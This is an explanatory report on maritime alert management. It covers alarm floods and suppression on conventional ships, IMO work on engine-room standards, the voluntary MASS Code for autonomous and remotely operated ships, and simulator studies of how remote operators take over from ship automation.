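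Some alarms are easy to suppress, such as those Viking Sky's system raised for a generator that was already out of service. The engineers could have suppressed them as soon as they knew the generator would not run. A blackout is much harder because the software has to identify which alarm points to the cause, and that may not be the first to arrive. In the first shutdowns on Viking Sky, some 50 other alarms arrived before those for low oil pressure, which was the cause. Software that treated the earliest alarm as the cause might have hidden the low oil pressure alarms as consequences. The blackout screen that the ship's managers added later avoids this risk, provided the full alarm list stays available.

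Suppression software can also mistake a fault for the result of a deliberate action. On Stena Scandica, the engineers decided to cut power to the burning deck. A suppression rule might have attributed the dead emergency switchboard to that decision, when the actual cause was a circuit breaker.

Suppression also has to end at the right moment. If a pump fails to restart when the power returns, its alarm is no longer a consequence of the blackout, and the engineers need to hear it. ABS lists uncontrolled suppression as an alarm problem, alongside floods and nuisance alarms.

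### Alerts that depend on the ship's situation

An alert can be useful for only part of a voyage. The route-corridor alarm that troubled the cruise-ship captain is valuable on a coastal passage, where it can warn the crew that the ship is drifting off its track. During arrivals, it sounded almost continuously while the bridge team was already watching the channel. A harbour mode could mute the alarm and keep the corridor visible on the chart.

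Engine rooms could use modes too. Schliemann-Haug's team mapped a passenger ferry's alarms for a year and found them concentrated near the shore and in port. Some machinery normally stops in port, and low pressure in a stopped pump doesn't require an engineer.

In *Improving the Alert Management System on the Bridge of OSVs*, a presentation on offshore vessels, Van de Merwe (2016) described the alert system as "least effective when it is needed most". Modes address that complaint, but only if the ship is in the right one. If an officer forgets to leave harbour mode, the corridor alarm will be silent on the night passage that follows. Something similar happened on the *Royal Majesty*, where nobody reset the depth alarm from zero after leaving Bermuda.

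Switching modes automatically would remove the risk that the officer forgets, but it depends on accurate sensor data. On Royal Majesty, a system that chose its mode from the ship's position would have used a false position. The officer at least needs a permanent display of which alerts the current mode is suppressing.

### Risk-based collision warnings

Most collision alarms use fixed limits of distance and time. Two ships heading straight toward each other at 15 knots each close at 30 knots, so a 12-minute limit triggers an alarm when they are six miles apart. In a busy strait this can happen with one ship after another, even when all are keeping to their own side and will pass safely.

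A risk-based warning would also depend on the kind of encounter, the room to manoeuvre and the time the officer's own ship needs to turn. Suppose the ship needs five minutes to turn clear and the system allows another three for the officer to assess the traffic. The warning would come eight minutes before the closest approach, when the ships were four miles apart. If the other ship had altered course by then, there would be no alarm.

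The officer gets fewer alarms but four minutes less warning of a real danger. The system also has to predict what the other ship will do, often from data sent by that ship, and Baldauf's group found that these data were sometimes wrong. A ship that appears to be passing safely may also turn late and unexpectedly. The collision regulations require officers to assume that a risk exists if there is any doubt, so a system that stays silent in doubtful cases would conflict with that rule. A sensible compromise would be to reduce the sound for encounters that look safe but keep marking them on the radar.

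### How aircraft rules deal with several alerts at once

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates alerts on large aeroplanes through certification rule CS-25.1322. The top class, a warning, needs an immediate response, like an alarm under BAM. A caution needs immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory needs awareness and may need a later response.

The rule requires designers to rank warnings and cautions within each class where necessary. BAM's central display lists alerts of equal priority in the order they occurred, so it doesn't help an officer with six alarms choose between them.

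Aircraft pilots must also be able to detect and understand alerts when several occur together. EASA's guidance on showing compliance calls for testing alerts alone and in combination, in the relevant phases of flight. A BAM test covers one product at a time, so it does not show how an officer would cope if the radar, electronic chart and autopilot all sounded alarms at once.

Aircraft designers minimise nuisance alerts and may also hold back some alerts in particular phases of flight. Many airliners, for example, suppress less urgent alerts during take-off. If a faulty alerting system makes a distracting noise, the crew must have a way to stop it that they can't operate by accident or out of habit. The flight deck must then show clearly that the alert is suppressed. The officers of CSL Thames had no such indication that their ECDIS alarm was disconnected.

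This approach is easier to apply to aircraft, because one manufacturer is responsible for the whole flight deck and builds many copies of it. A shipyard assembles a bridge from several companies' products, sometimes for a single ship. The products would probably have to be tested together after installation, and someone, like the integrator that DNV GL proposed in 2016, would have to be responsible for the result. CS-25.1322 does not set a maximum number of alerts per hour either, but relies on design and testing to keep the number manageable.

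### The response to Viking Sky

NSIA's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) recommended that the Norwegian Maritime Authority propose an IMO standard for engine-room alarms (recommendation 2024/18T). The authority's first public response focused on oil tanks and spare generating capacity and did not mention the alarm recommendation. It later took the matter to the IMO, according to Lloyd's Register's *From research to regulation* (2026). In 2025 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed to develop performance standards for engine control room alert management (ECRAM), with a target date of 2028.

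Members disagreed about where to start. According to the European Commission's *Non-paper on the position of the European Union* (2026), Norway proposed applying the 2010 bridge resolution to engine control rooms with minor amendments, and China suggested changes to Norway's text. The cruise lines' association CLIA and the pilots' association IMPA wanted the IMO to agree on principles first, pay more attention to how alarms affect seafarers' decisions, and use IEC 62682 as a reference. Denmark submitted an analysis comparing ships' alarm data with that standard.

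IMarEST called it "technically inappropriate" to align the new standard with BAM. It argued that a bridge always has someone on watch, whereas engineers come and go and use alarms to trace a fault through connected machinery.

Norway's approach would have been quicker and would have supplied the ranking that Viking Sky lacked. But its critics are right that a thousand alarms in ten seconds would still be far too many to read, however well ranked.

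The sub-committee agreed on an outline and a road map in January 2026, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)* (2026). A correspondence group coordinated by the Danish Maritime Authority is working on the text until the next session in 2027. Lloyd's Register's *SDC 12 summary report* adds that members agreed on high-level principles. IMPA reported that BAM was rejected as a model, but neither summary mentions this. At an industry panel later in the year, CIMAC (2026), the engine builders' international council, still described ECRAM as an emerging standard. Norway has done what NSIA asked, but engine rooms do not yet have the standard.

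Changes to the Code on Alerts and Indicators are to follow once ECRAM is finished. An earlier revision of the Code was slow. The IMO agreed in 2011 to review the 2009 version, but in February 2024 the classification societies' association, IACS, was still asking for the review to begin, in its *Proposal to transfer the output Review of the 2009 Code on Alerts* (2024). By the end of 2025 a new version was before the IMO Assembly for adoption.

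### Numerical limits

The IMO has not adopted a limit on alarm rates for bridges or engine rooms, and the IEC's limits are still in a standard for process plants. Among the classification societies, ABS says its rules require alarm systems to be prioritised and "designed to prevent flooding", but its 2025 guide gives no maximum rate. Lloyd's Register is preparing a third volume of its research, which covers new ships and includes criteria that surveyors could use to check whether an alarm gives the crew a realistic chance to respond.

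An existing sea-trial test could be turned into a limit on alarms. Before a ship may leave its engine room unattended, the crew has to demonstrate four to six hours of unattended running while observers note any alarms. Schliemann-Haug suggests that a long-term version could require 95% of such periods to be free of alarms. On the ships he studied, 38% to 84% of the periods had at least one alarm, far more than the 5% this limit would allow.

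A surveyor could check a limit like this using the logs that automation systems already keep. But a crew under pressure to meet it might find it easier to lower an alarm threshold than to repair a machine, as the engineers on Viking Sky probably did. Unless the system recorded such changes, a surveyor counting alarms would see that there were fewer of them but not why.

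## What do the rules for automated and remotely controlled ships require?

The IMO adopted its first safety code for automated and remotely controlled ships in May 2026, but the code is voluntary and will probably remain so until at least 2032. It extends the principles of bridge alert management to people who supervise ships from shore. Under the code, a human should be able to take over at any time, and a ship that can no longer operate within its approved limits should enter a safe state that its designers chose in advance. However, the code has no general rule that a ship must enter this state when nobody answers an alert.

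### From steering to supervising

On a conventional bridge, the autopilot often steers, while the officer watches the traffic, decides when to turn and gives the order. On an automated ship, software can do all of this, and a human checks its decisions and steps in when necessary.

The new code is the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code. Its text, an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), divides control into acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. People and machines can share this work in several ways:

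| Arrangement | Who acquires information | Who analyses it | Who decides | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with an autopilot | Officer and instruments | Mostly the officer | Officer | Autopilot |
| Officer with an AI look-out | Officer, instruments and cameras | Officer and software | Officer | Autopilot |
| Remote control | The ship's sensors | Mostly the remote operator | Remote operator | The ship, on command |
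| Autonomous navigation | The ship's sensors | Software | Software, unless a human overrides it | The ship |

Someone supervising an autonomous ship may have to work out the whole situation before they can tell what an alert refers to, whereas an officer who is already following the traffic can often tell at once.

A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. An operator there cannot look out at the sea or walk to a machine. On Stena Scandica, someone had to go to the emergency generator to find the open circuit breaker. With no crew on board, a remote operator would have needed a sensor on that breaker or had to wait for someone to board the ship.

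Only a limited number of ships are crewless or remotely operated, though a growing number are on trial, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). In *MASS Momentum* (2026), Michael Kei of ABS sees the industry moving away from the idea of fully unmanned ships. He expects a range of supervised and remotely supported operations that still rely on people, on board or ashore.

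One of the trials, the second stage of Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, used four vessels and two remote operations centres, according to the main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*. The project is meant to prepare the technology, regulations and working methods for commercial use.

### Voluntary until at least 2032

The MASS Code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS and to the centres that operate them. It does not apply to passenger ships, including an automated version of Viking Sky or Stena Scandica. A flag state uses the code where it considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. SOLAS and the collision regulations still apply.

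| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The IMO adopts the voluntary code |
| 1 July 2026 | The code takes effect |
| 14–18 December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee meets to plan a trial period |
| 2028 | Work begins on a mandatory version |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the mandatory version |
| 1 January 2032 | Expected entry into force |

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms the July start and the code's non-mandatory status. The December dates come from IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Several delegations thought the later dates unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept it.

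During the trial period, which the IMO calls the experience-building phase, governments and companies are to report how the voluntary code works in practice. In May, the working group ran out of time to design this phase, so the committee still has to decide what data to collect.

The committee also left some of the questions most relevant to alerts for the trial period. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on how humans and automation interact, and the committee agreed to consider them then. The Cook Islands objected that the draft paid too little attention to the human element in general. A ship approved in 2027 could therefore comply fully with the code before the IMO has decided how the ship's supervisors should work with the software.

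### BAM moves ashore

Under the MASS Code, alerts on the ship and in the remote centre should follow "the basic principles" of the 2010 BAM resolution. Each situation should produce only one alert if practicable, and the alert should help the operator understand the consequences and decide what to do. Its sound should lead the operator to the right screen. Only the operator responsible for the task should be able to silence or acknowledge it, although colleagues may see it on their own screens.

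These principles cover more than they do on a conventional ship, because the alert system should handle everything needed to run the ship and the centre, including machinery. This is surprising because IMPA reported that an IMO sub-committee had rejected BAM as a model for engine-room alerts only four months earlier. The code refers to the resolution "as may be amended", so improvements to BAM should apply under the code too.

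Automated ships also need alerts that conventional ships do not have. IMO gives these examples:

- The ship is entering a safe state, or has recognised that it needs to.
- The ship has left its approved limits but cannot enter a safe state.
- A failure has removed a back-up or made the operation significantly riskier.
- A critical system has exceeded the conditions it can handle, or is about to.
- The remote centre has lost power, a workstation, communications or software.

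One fault could set off most of these alerts. If a centre loses power, its workstations may fail, the link to the ship may drop, and the ship may enter a safe state. The operator mainly needs to know that the centre no longer controls the ship, and a single alert reporting this would best fit the code's principle of one alert per situation.

The company should also carry out an "alert management optimization" based on how it plans to use the ship. This could become a review of whether each alert should exist, which BAM lacks. But the code does not describe a method or set a maximum alert rate, so a company could meet this provision with very little work.

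The result should be easier to measure than on most bridges. Ships under the code should store operating data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what happened, including automated decisions. If the logs include alerts, as they probably should, the IMO could ask for alert rates during the trial period.

### Alerts from several ships

A workstation that shows alerts from more than one ship should group them by ship and let the operator hand a ship's alerts to another workstation. If one ship catches fire, the operator could pass the other ships' alerts to a colleague, provided one is free.

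Under another provision, which may add to the load, abnormal conditions that concern more than one ship "should be classified as alarms", whatever their priority would otherwise be. If a satellite fault caused three ships to lose one position receiver each, leaving each ship with two good ones, the remote centre would get an alarm for what might be a silent caution on a single ship.

The higher priority makes sense because a fault that affects several ships at once may have a common cause and soon get worse. But the code also aims to minimise high-priority alerts, and treating simultaneous but unrelated minor faults on two ships as an alarm would only distract the operator. The code's wording does not clearly separate these cases.

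### How many ships can one operator supervise?

The MASS Code sets no limit on the number of ships per operator. The flag state approves minimum staffing for each ship and for the centre that operates it. A centre that operates several ships needs a plan for sharing watches and other tasks, and every flag state involved has to approve the plan. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review.

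When companies apply for approval, they have to describe how they divide tasks between people and machines, in enough detail for the flag state to evaluate the operators' workload. The figures from the Rijeka studies show why this matters. Suppose each ship produces four alerts an hour, and each takes 1.4 minutes to handle:

| Ships per operator | Time spent on alerts each hour | Average wait before the operator starts on an alert |
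|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 11.2 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 28 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 10 | 56 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

Going from five ships to ten doubles the work but makes the average wait 16 times as long. The waits come from the same queueing formula used earlier for a single bridge. In practice the operator would deal with the most urgent alerts first, but a storm could set off many alerts on several ships at once. The Rijeka figures also come from conventional bridges, so they are only a rough guide to remote centres.

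Remote operators should be at least as well qualified as STCW requires officers at sea to be, and should have extra training in remote work. STCW requires a navigating officer on watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as the chartroom. The MASS Code lets a flag state treat a remote centre as a directly associated place, even if it is hundreds of miles from the ship. According to IMO, one delegation objected that nobody yet has enough experience of remote centres to justify this.

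Flag states may also count remote work as equivalent to time at sea when operators renew their certificates. That makes it easier to keep experienced people in remote centres, but some of them could go years without standing a watch on a ship.

Every ship must have one master at a time, who may be on board or in a remote centre. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. A different master can take over during the voyage. The code's staffing provisions don't prevent one person from being master of several ships at once. The code also calls for the master to "receive alerts" at all times. Taken literally, this would send the master even routine alerts that an officer on a conventional ship would handle alone.

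### Taking over control

The people responsible for an automated ship should be able to understand what its systems report, check their decisions and override them. IMO also expects them to be "always" able and prepared to take over automated functions without putting the task at risk. The navigation system's override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of that system.

An operator who can override the automation immediately may take control before knowing what to do. The code therefore calls for "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before taking over, but it does not define ample time. The American nuclear standard is far more specific, since it limits operators to half the available time, and designers could test a similar rule for ships on a simulator. If an automated ship warns its operator eight minutes before a possible collision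 and needs five minutes to turn clear, the operator has three minutes to respond and, under the nuclear rule, should need no more than 90 seconds.

Operators should take part in testing the systems in realistic conditions before the ship gets its certificates. These tests could reveal a warning that comes too late, but only if they include situations where the operator doesn't expect to take over.

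### The safe state

IMO calls the limits within which a ship can operate safely its operational envelope. These can include wind, wave height, communications coverage and traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. When a ship cannot stay inside its envelope, it should enter a predefined "fallback state". Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship has approval to navigate itself with at least one working radar:

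1. One of its two radars fails. The ship is still within its envelope and can continue, but the operator should get an alert because there is no longer a back-up.
2. The second radar fails. The ship is now outside its envelope and should enter a fallback state. It might slow down and hold its position in clear water.
3. The engine fails, so the ship can no longer hold its position. If it has no other fallback state available, a contingency plan should begin, which might involve sending a tug.

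The code does not list acceptable fallback states, because the safest one depends on the ship and its location. Anchoring may be sensible near the coast but is impossible in deep water. Stopping in a busy traffic lane could create a new collision risk, yet a limit on the number of nearby ships would tend to trigger the fallback there. An alert before the ship exceeds its limits would help if it gave the operator time to choose another route.

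Viking Sky could not have held its position after its blackout, so a fallback that depended on the engines would have been useless. The code allows for this by calling for more than one independent fallback state where the risk assessment shows a need. Recovery could also be harder without a crew, since Viking Sky's crew had to do some resets at the engines.

### Losing the link

The connection between ship and centre should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity falls, more important data should take precedence, in an order the company sets in advance. The code does not specify where alerts belong in that order. An operator steering by camera may need the video more than a list of minor alerts, but should not lose a fire alarm to make room for it.

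If the connection becomes too poor or fails, the ship should enter a fallback state "when necessary". A ship under remote control would need to do so almost at once, while one that navigates itself might be able to continue safely, if its approval allows it. The rule is stricter if a security incident causes the loss of communications. The ship should then enter a fallback state and stay in it until it has a secure connection.

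The ship should notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but it may be unable to if the link is down. The operator would see only that the connection had failed, would have to use the approved plan to work out what the ship was probably doing, and could not override the fallback. The fallback therefore has to work without help from the centre, and the MASS Code requires the ship's machinery and electrical systems to tolerate a lost connection.

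### When nobody responds

The MASS Code contains no general rule for an operator who fails to respond to a warning while the link is working and the ship is within its operational envelope. For example, the operator might be asleep when a warning sounds that another ship is approaching. The Code's fallback provisions depend on the condition of the ship, the connection and the security of the centre, not on whether anyone has responded.

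Fire alarms are an exception. If nobody acknowledges one, a second alarm should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. On an uncrewed ship, only the alarm at the control stations would reach anyone.

BAM's escalation of unanswered warnings may help, but whether it is part of the "basic principles" is open to interpretation. SOLAS also requires a bridge watch alarm, but an uncrewed ship would have no one aboard to respond to it. The MASS Code does not mention an equivalent for remote centres, though a flag state could require one.

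A company could close the gap by including the operator's response in the operational envelope. If an alert went unanswered for, say, three minutes, the ship would then be outside its envelope and would enter a fallback state. This would protect a ship whose operator was asleep or ill. But it could also stop a ship that was working properly because its operator was busy with another one, and operators might start acknowledging alerts without reading them to prevent that.

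### The AI Act and marine equipment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to marine equipment, which stays under the Marine Equipment Directive. The AI Act links the two laws through one paragraph that it adds to Article 8 of the Directive.

The European Commission's *Article 105* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, after amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. When AI systems are safety components, the Commission must "take into account" the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This duty applies to the Commission, not to manufacturers, and is weaker than a duty to comply.

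It also applies only to the Commission's tasks under Article 8, which are promoting international standards for marine equipment and, in exceptional cases, writing its own technical specifications. The regulations that list the tests for each item come under a different article of the Directive. The equivalent amendment for railways does mention implementing acts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 106 Amendment to Directive (EU) 2016/797* shows.

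The AI Act is therefore most likely to affect ships through international standards. The Commission could argue at the IMO for stronger human oversight, the IEC could write a test for it, and the Commission could then make that test compulsory. For BAM, this process took more than a decade. The marine equipment regulation that took effect in August 2026 added no new kinds of equipment, so it did not create an entry for autonomous navigation systems or AI look-outs.

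The Commission must take into account several requirements, including human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The MASS Code covers most of this, but its closest provision on over-reliance is that watch duties should "maintain operational attentiveness". The AI Act's wording seems more useful, given that the officers on Royal Majesty relied too much on automation.

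### Where BAM applies

The 2010 resolution, the MASS Code and EU law overlap, but none of them covers every automated system:

| System | BAM's status |
|---|---|
| Radar, ECDIS or autopilot on an EU-flagged ship | Compulsory test for newly installed equipment |
| AI look-out on a crewed bridge | The 2010 resolution covers its alerts, but EU law has no specific test for it |
| Remote centre for a cargo ship | BAM's basic principles apply through the voluntary MASS Code |
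| Remote centre for a passenger ship | Outside the MASS Code, so the flag state decides |
| Engine control room on a conventional ship | Not covered, and the IMO is developing a separate standard |

AI look-outs use cameras and image-recognition software to detect other vessels and objects, and some can alert the officer. They may spot a small wooden boat that has no AIS and gives a weak radar echo. But they do not replace the human look-out that the collision regulations require, so the crew must still keep a look-out while handling another source of alerts.

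It is unclear whether such a system brings a ship under the MASS Code. According to the code's preamble, the technology must be autonomous or remotely operated and must augment or replace work the crew would otherwise do; more advanced automation alone is not enough. A camera that helps the look-out arguably augments that work, but a flag state may well decide that the existing rules are sufficient for a fully crewed ship.

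Because the 2010 resolution applies to every alert on the bridge, the camera's alerts should have the right priority and category. However, the IMO does not require ships to carry an AI look-out, so its manufacturer has no reason under the Directive to have it tested. Its alerts may also lack standard numbers that another company's navigation system could recognise. When a ferry approaches, the radar, the AIS and the camera could each raise a collision alert, and the officer would have to work out that all three were about the same ferry.

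## Which lessons from bridge alarms apply to supervising automation?

Two bridge rules, giving one alert per situation and explaining it on request, apply to supervising automation with little change. The rules on ranking, escalation and surviving a central failure need more adapting, because a supervisor may be watching several ships and know little about the one that needs help. None of the rules helps if the automation makes a mistake without raising an alert. The evidence comes from a few small studies, mostly in simulators, and nobody has tested some of the rules on remote operators.

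### Twenty seconds to take over

In the most informative experiment, 16 experienced navigators and 16 regular video game players supervised a simulated ferry, milliAmpere2, from a shore control room (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024, *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*). The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built the real milliAmpere2, a small autonomous passenger ferry, to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim.

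The ferry detected a boat 40 metres away and stopped to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat, which would hit it unless the participant switched to manual control and steered clear with a joystick. The researchers varied the time before the collision, whether a warning appeared, and whether the participant had been watching for 5 or 30 minutes. Some participants supervised one ferry in light traffic, and others supervised three in heavier traffic.

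| Time before the collision | Warning | Took over in time, one ferry | Took over in time, three ferries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Yes | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | No | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | No | 100% | 100% |

Each participant completed two interventions, so these percentages come from at most about eight trials per condition, and one or two slower people could have changed them noticeably. The three-ferry condition also had 15 boats in the canal instead of fewer than ten, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more ferries from the effect of more traffic.

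Many people who took over in time had little distance to spare. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the two vessels. In their statistical model, the chance of an adequate takeover is 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) report in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* that the longer wait in the same experiment affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Half an hour is a weak test, though, compared with a four-hour watch. The navigators did no better than the gamers, but this may reflect skill at steering a small boat with a joystick more than skill at judging traffic among large ships.

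In a Japanese trial described in *Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026), a captain wearing an eye tracker and a heart monitor watched replayed voyages of four vessels without intervening. Where the captain looked depended on how congested the water was, and mental workload stayed stable. Workload may well rise, though, when one of the ships needs help.

### Starting without the picture

Unlike an officer on watch, a remote operator may be watching a different ship when a collision alarm sounds. The operator also can't feel the ship roll or hear its engine. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, expects that losing such physical cues will make operators depend more on their technology.

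Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond*, tested the most extreme version of this. They hid a ship simulator's display behind a whiteboard until the participant received control, when another vessel was already close. Among those who avoided a collision, students and junior officers reacted fairly quickly because they judged they had too little time to understand the situation and first tried to gain time and distance. Captains reacted later because they gathered information first. Both approaches could succeed, so reaction speed is a poor measure of how well someone takes over.

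The closest evidence from large ships concerns masters called to the bridge by an officer, who also start without knowing the situation. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 masters in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025). In their most stressful call, respondents took an average of 3.1 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, out of 8.1 minutes available. In emergencies generally, a few needed as long as ten minutes. The masters recalled these times from memory, and the times include a walk to the bridge that a remote operator would not have to make.

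The number of ships an operator supervises probably matters more than whether the operator is on board or ashore. The officers on Royal Majesty misunderstood their situation for more than a day despite being on board, and a remote operator with only one ship might follow it as closely as an officer on board would. When the NTNU ferry gave no warning and left 20 seconds to respond, people supervising one ferry took over in time in three-quarters of cases, but people supervising three never did.

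### Mistakes that raise no alert

In the trials without a warning, the ferry's automation stopped for the first boat, as its designers intended. It had no response to the second boat and did not alert the participant to this. An alert system cannot rank, escalate or explain an alert that was never raised, so any response depended on the participant noticing the boat.

Instruments on a conventional bridge can also fail silently, but the officer there is normally deciding where the ship goes and may notice that its movements don't fit the plan. A supervisor who leaves those decisions to software may have no plan of their own to compare with the ship's movements.

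One remedy is a separate collision monitor that raises an alert when the automation has not. It needs its own sensors and software, because a monitor that shares the automation's camera will also miss any boat the camera doesn't pick up. The monitor will also raise false alarms, and operators may learn to dismiss them as officers do on the bridge.

Another remedy is for the operator to check each ship regularly. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that remote operators remain able to verify the system's performance independently, so in practice they need to see radar and camera data as well as the software's conclusions. If an operator looks at three ships for 20 seconds each, each ship goes unwatched for 40 seconds between looks. With ten ships, the gap is three minutes. Such gaps could be acceptable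 at sea, where a collision may take 12 minutes to develop, but in the Trondheim canal, a hazard that left 20 seconds to respond could begin and end between two looks.

### Three ships in congested water

Kato (2026), *Monitoring of One Vessel*, another part of the Japanese project, provides a realistic alert setting. In its remote-centre simulator, an automated ship raised an alert if another vessel was due, within 12 minutes, to pass closer than a set distance, such as 0.7 nautical miles ahead.

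Suppose one operator supervises three ships with this setting. They enter a busy strait, and within a few seconds all three raise an alarm, each for a different vessel 12 minutes away. The ships need different amounts of time to turn clear after an order. These turning times are assumptions:

| Ship, in order of alarm | Time to turn clear | Latest time for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Small coaster | 3 minutes | 9 minutes after the alarm |
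| Container ship | 5 minutes | 7 minutes after the alarm |
| Loaded tanker | 8 minutes | 4 minutes after the alarm |

Nobody appears to have measured how long a remote operator needs to understand such an encounter and give an order on a large ship. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites first experiments on automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. At NTNU, everyone who had 60 seconds took over in time, though often with too little room. The masters' three minutes are probably on the high side because of the walk. The times per ship below are therefore also assumptions, with one minute based loosely on the ferry and three on the masters:

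| Time needed per ship | Operator follows the order of the alarms | Operator starts with the earliest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | All in time | All in time |
| 2 minutes | Tanker 2 minutes late | All in time |
| 3 minutes | Tanker 5 minutes late | All in time, but no margin for the coaster |
| 4 minutes | Container ship 1 minute late, tanker 8 | Container ship 1 minute late, coaster 3 |

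An operator who handles the ships in the best order can save all three, as long as each takes no more than three minutes. To meet the American nuclear standard's limit of half the available time, they would have to deal with each ship in 90 seconds.

The example is optimistic in assuming that the other vessels keep their course, that the operator can leave a ship as soon as the order is given, and that nobody needs to talk by radio. It is pessimistic in having all the alarms arrive together. If they came five minutes apart, an operator who needed three minutes per ship would handle each one before the next, whatever order they came in. A centre could therefore gain a lot by staggering the ships' arrivals, or by assigning ships bound for the same strait to different operators.

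### One alert per situation

This rule also applies to supervising automation, where an operator with several ships has even less time to sort out duplicates. The evidence for it comes mainly from alarm floods on conventional ships. In the NTNU experiment, a warning raised timely takeovers from none to 75% in the hardest condition, but the experiment did not compare one alert with several.

Software needs to treat each ship as a separate situation, even when three ships in one strait could reasonably be seen as a single traffic problem. A combined alert would hide differences in how long the operator has to act, such as four minutes for a tanker and nine for a coaster.

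Combining sensors also has a drawback when the automation may be wrong. If the camera detects a boat that the radar has missed, that disagreement may be the operator's best clue, so the single alert should show which sensors support it. *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, Tsipursky's article in *The Maritime Executive*, proposes exercises in which an AI tool gives a reassuring summary and the instructor supplies an observation that conflicts with it. The trainee has to explain the discrepancy before deciding what to trust. Officers could use that skill on a real watch only if their screens still showed the separate observations.

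### Ranking by urgency

The four priorities are too coarse for someone supervising several ships. All three alerts in the example are alarms, so BAM would list them in order of arrival, with the tanker last. At two minutes per ship, an operator who followed that list would reach the tanker too late.

A better list would rank alarms by the latest moment at which the operator can still act. IMO already wants bridge systems to help the team assess urgency when more than one situation needs handling. Ranking by time also fits the NTNU results, in which the time available affected takeovers more than any other factor tested.

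The deadline would be only an estimate, because another vessel may turn or speed up. The software would have to keep updating it, preferably without moving the alert the operator is reading. If the operator cannot save every ship, the likely consequences matter too, so a ferry full of passengers may have to come before a cargo ship with an earlier deadline.

### Escalation to another person

Calling a second person is still a good idea, but a fixed delay before the call does not suit ships with different deadlines. Suppose a colleague also needs three minutes per ship. The colleague would have to start on the tanker within one minute of its alarm, on the container ship within four and on the coaster within six. A three-minute delay would be fine for the container ship and the coaster but two minutes too long for the tanker.

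Bridge systems escalate only unanswered alerts, but an overloaded operator may well acknowledge all three alarms and then run out of time to resolve them. A remote centre could call a colleague as soon as the open alarms would take longer to resolve than the operator has. The calculation would be easy if the centre had realistic figures for how long each kind of alarm takes to handle.

The colleague arrives without knowing the situation, so a briefing matters. Of the 37 masters who rated both sources of information in their most stressful call, 27 found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge's messages and alarms effective. BAM allows an alarm to include a spoken message in English, which would help somewhat if the first operator is too busy to talk. But a message about one fault is a poor substitute for a briefing from the first operator, who can describe what has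 already been tried.

Kato's trial split the work between two operators from the start. One monitored the ship and reported signs of danger, and the other decided when and how to avoid a collision. The 16 deck officers who tried this filled in questionnaires about the skills it requires, but Kato reports no takeover times, so the trial does not show whether two people respond faster than one. The arrangement is also expensive if each ship needs two operators.

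### Explanations on request

This rule has the most direct support. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small NTNU study in which four experienced officers supervised an automated collision-avoidance system. Each officer watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined the manoeuvre the system proposed. The screen compared the proposal with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn the other way. For each comparison, it showed the one factor that most favoured the proposal, such as a greater passing distance.

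The officers found that the comparisons helped them understand the system, but their ratings suggested that the extra reading could slow them down. One paid little attention to the explanation in a simple encounter because the screen already showed the planned path clearly. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues conclude that explanations available on request may serve operators best, and the 2010 resolution recommends the same approach for alerts on a central display.

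The study by Jose and colleagues is a weak basis for a design rule because it had only four participants, who could pause and rewind the video. In a larger experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to the related doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, showing more of the system's reasoning affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance, but not their mental workload. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since they presented different information and Jose and colleagues relied on the officers' own impressions.

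Neither result shows whether explanations make people rely on automation too much. The system Jose and colleagues used had perfect data on the other vessels' positions. A real system that missed a fishing boat would also leave it out of the explanation, and the operator might find a well-argued manoeuvre more convincing than an unexplained one. The four officers were at least willing to disagree with the system. In one encounter with several ships, three of them declined its proposal because they wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a different manoeuvre, one that broke a collision rule.

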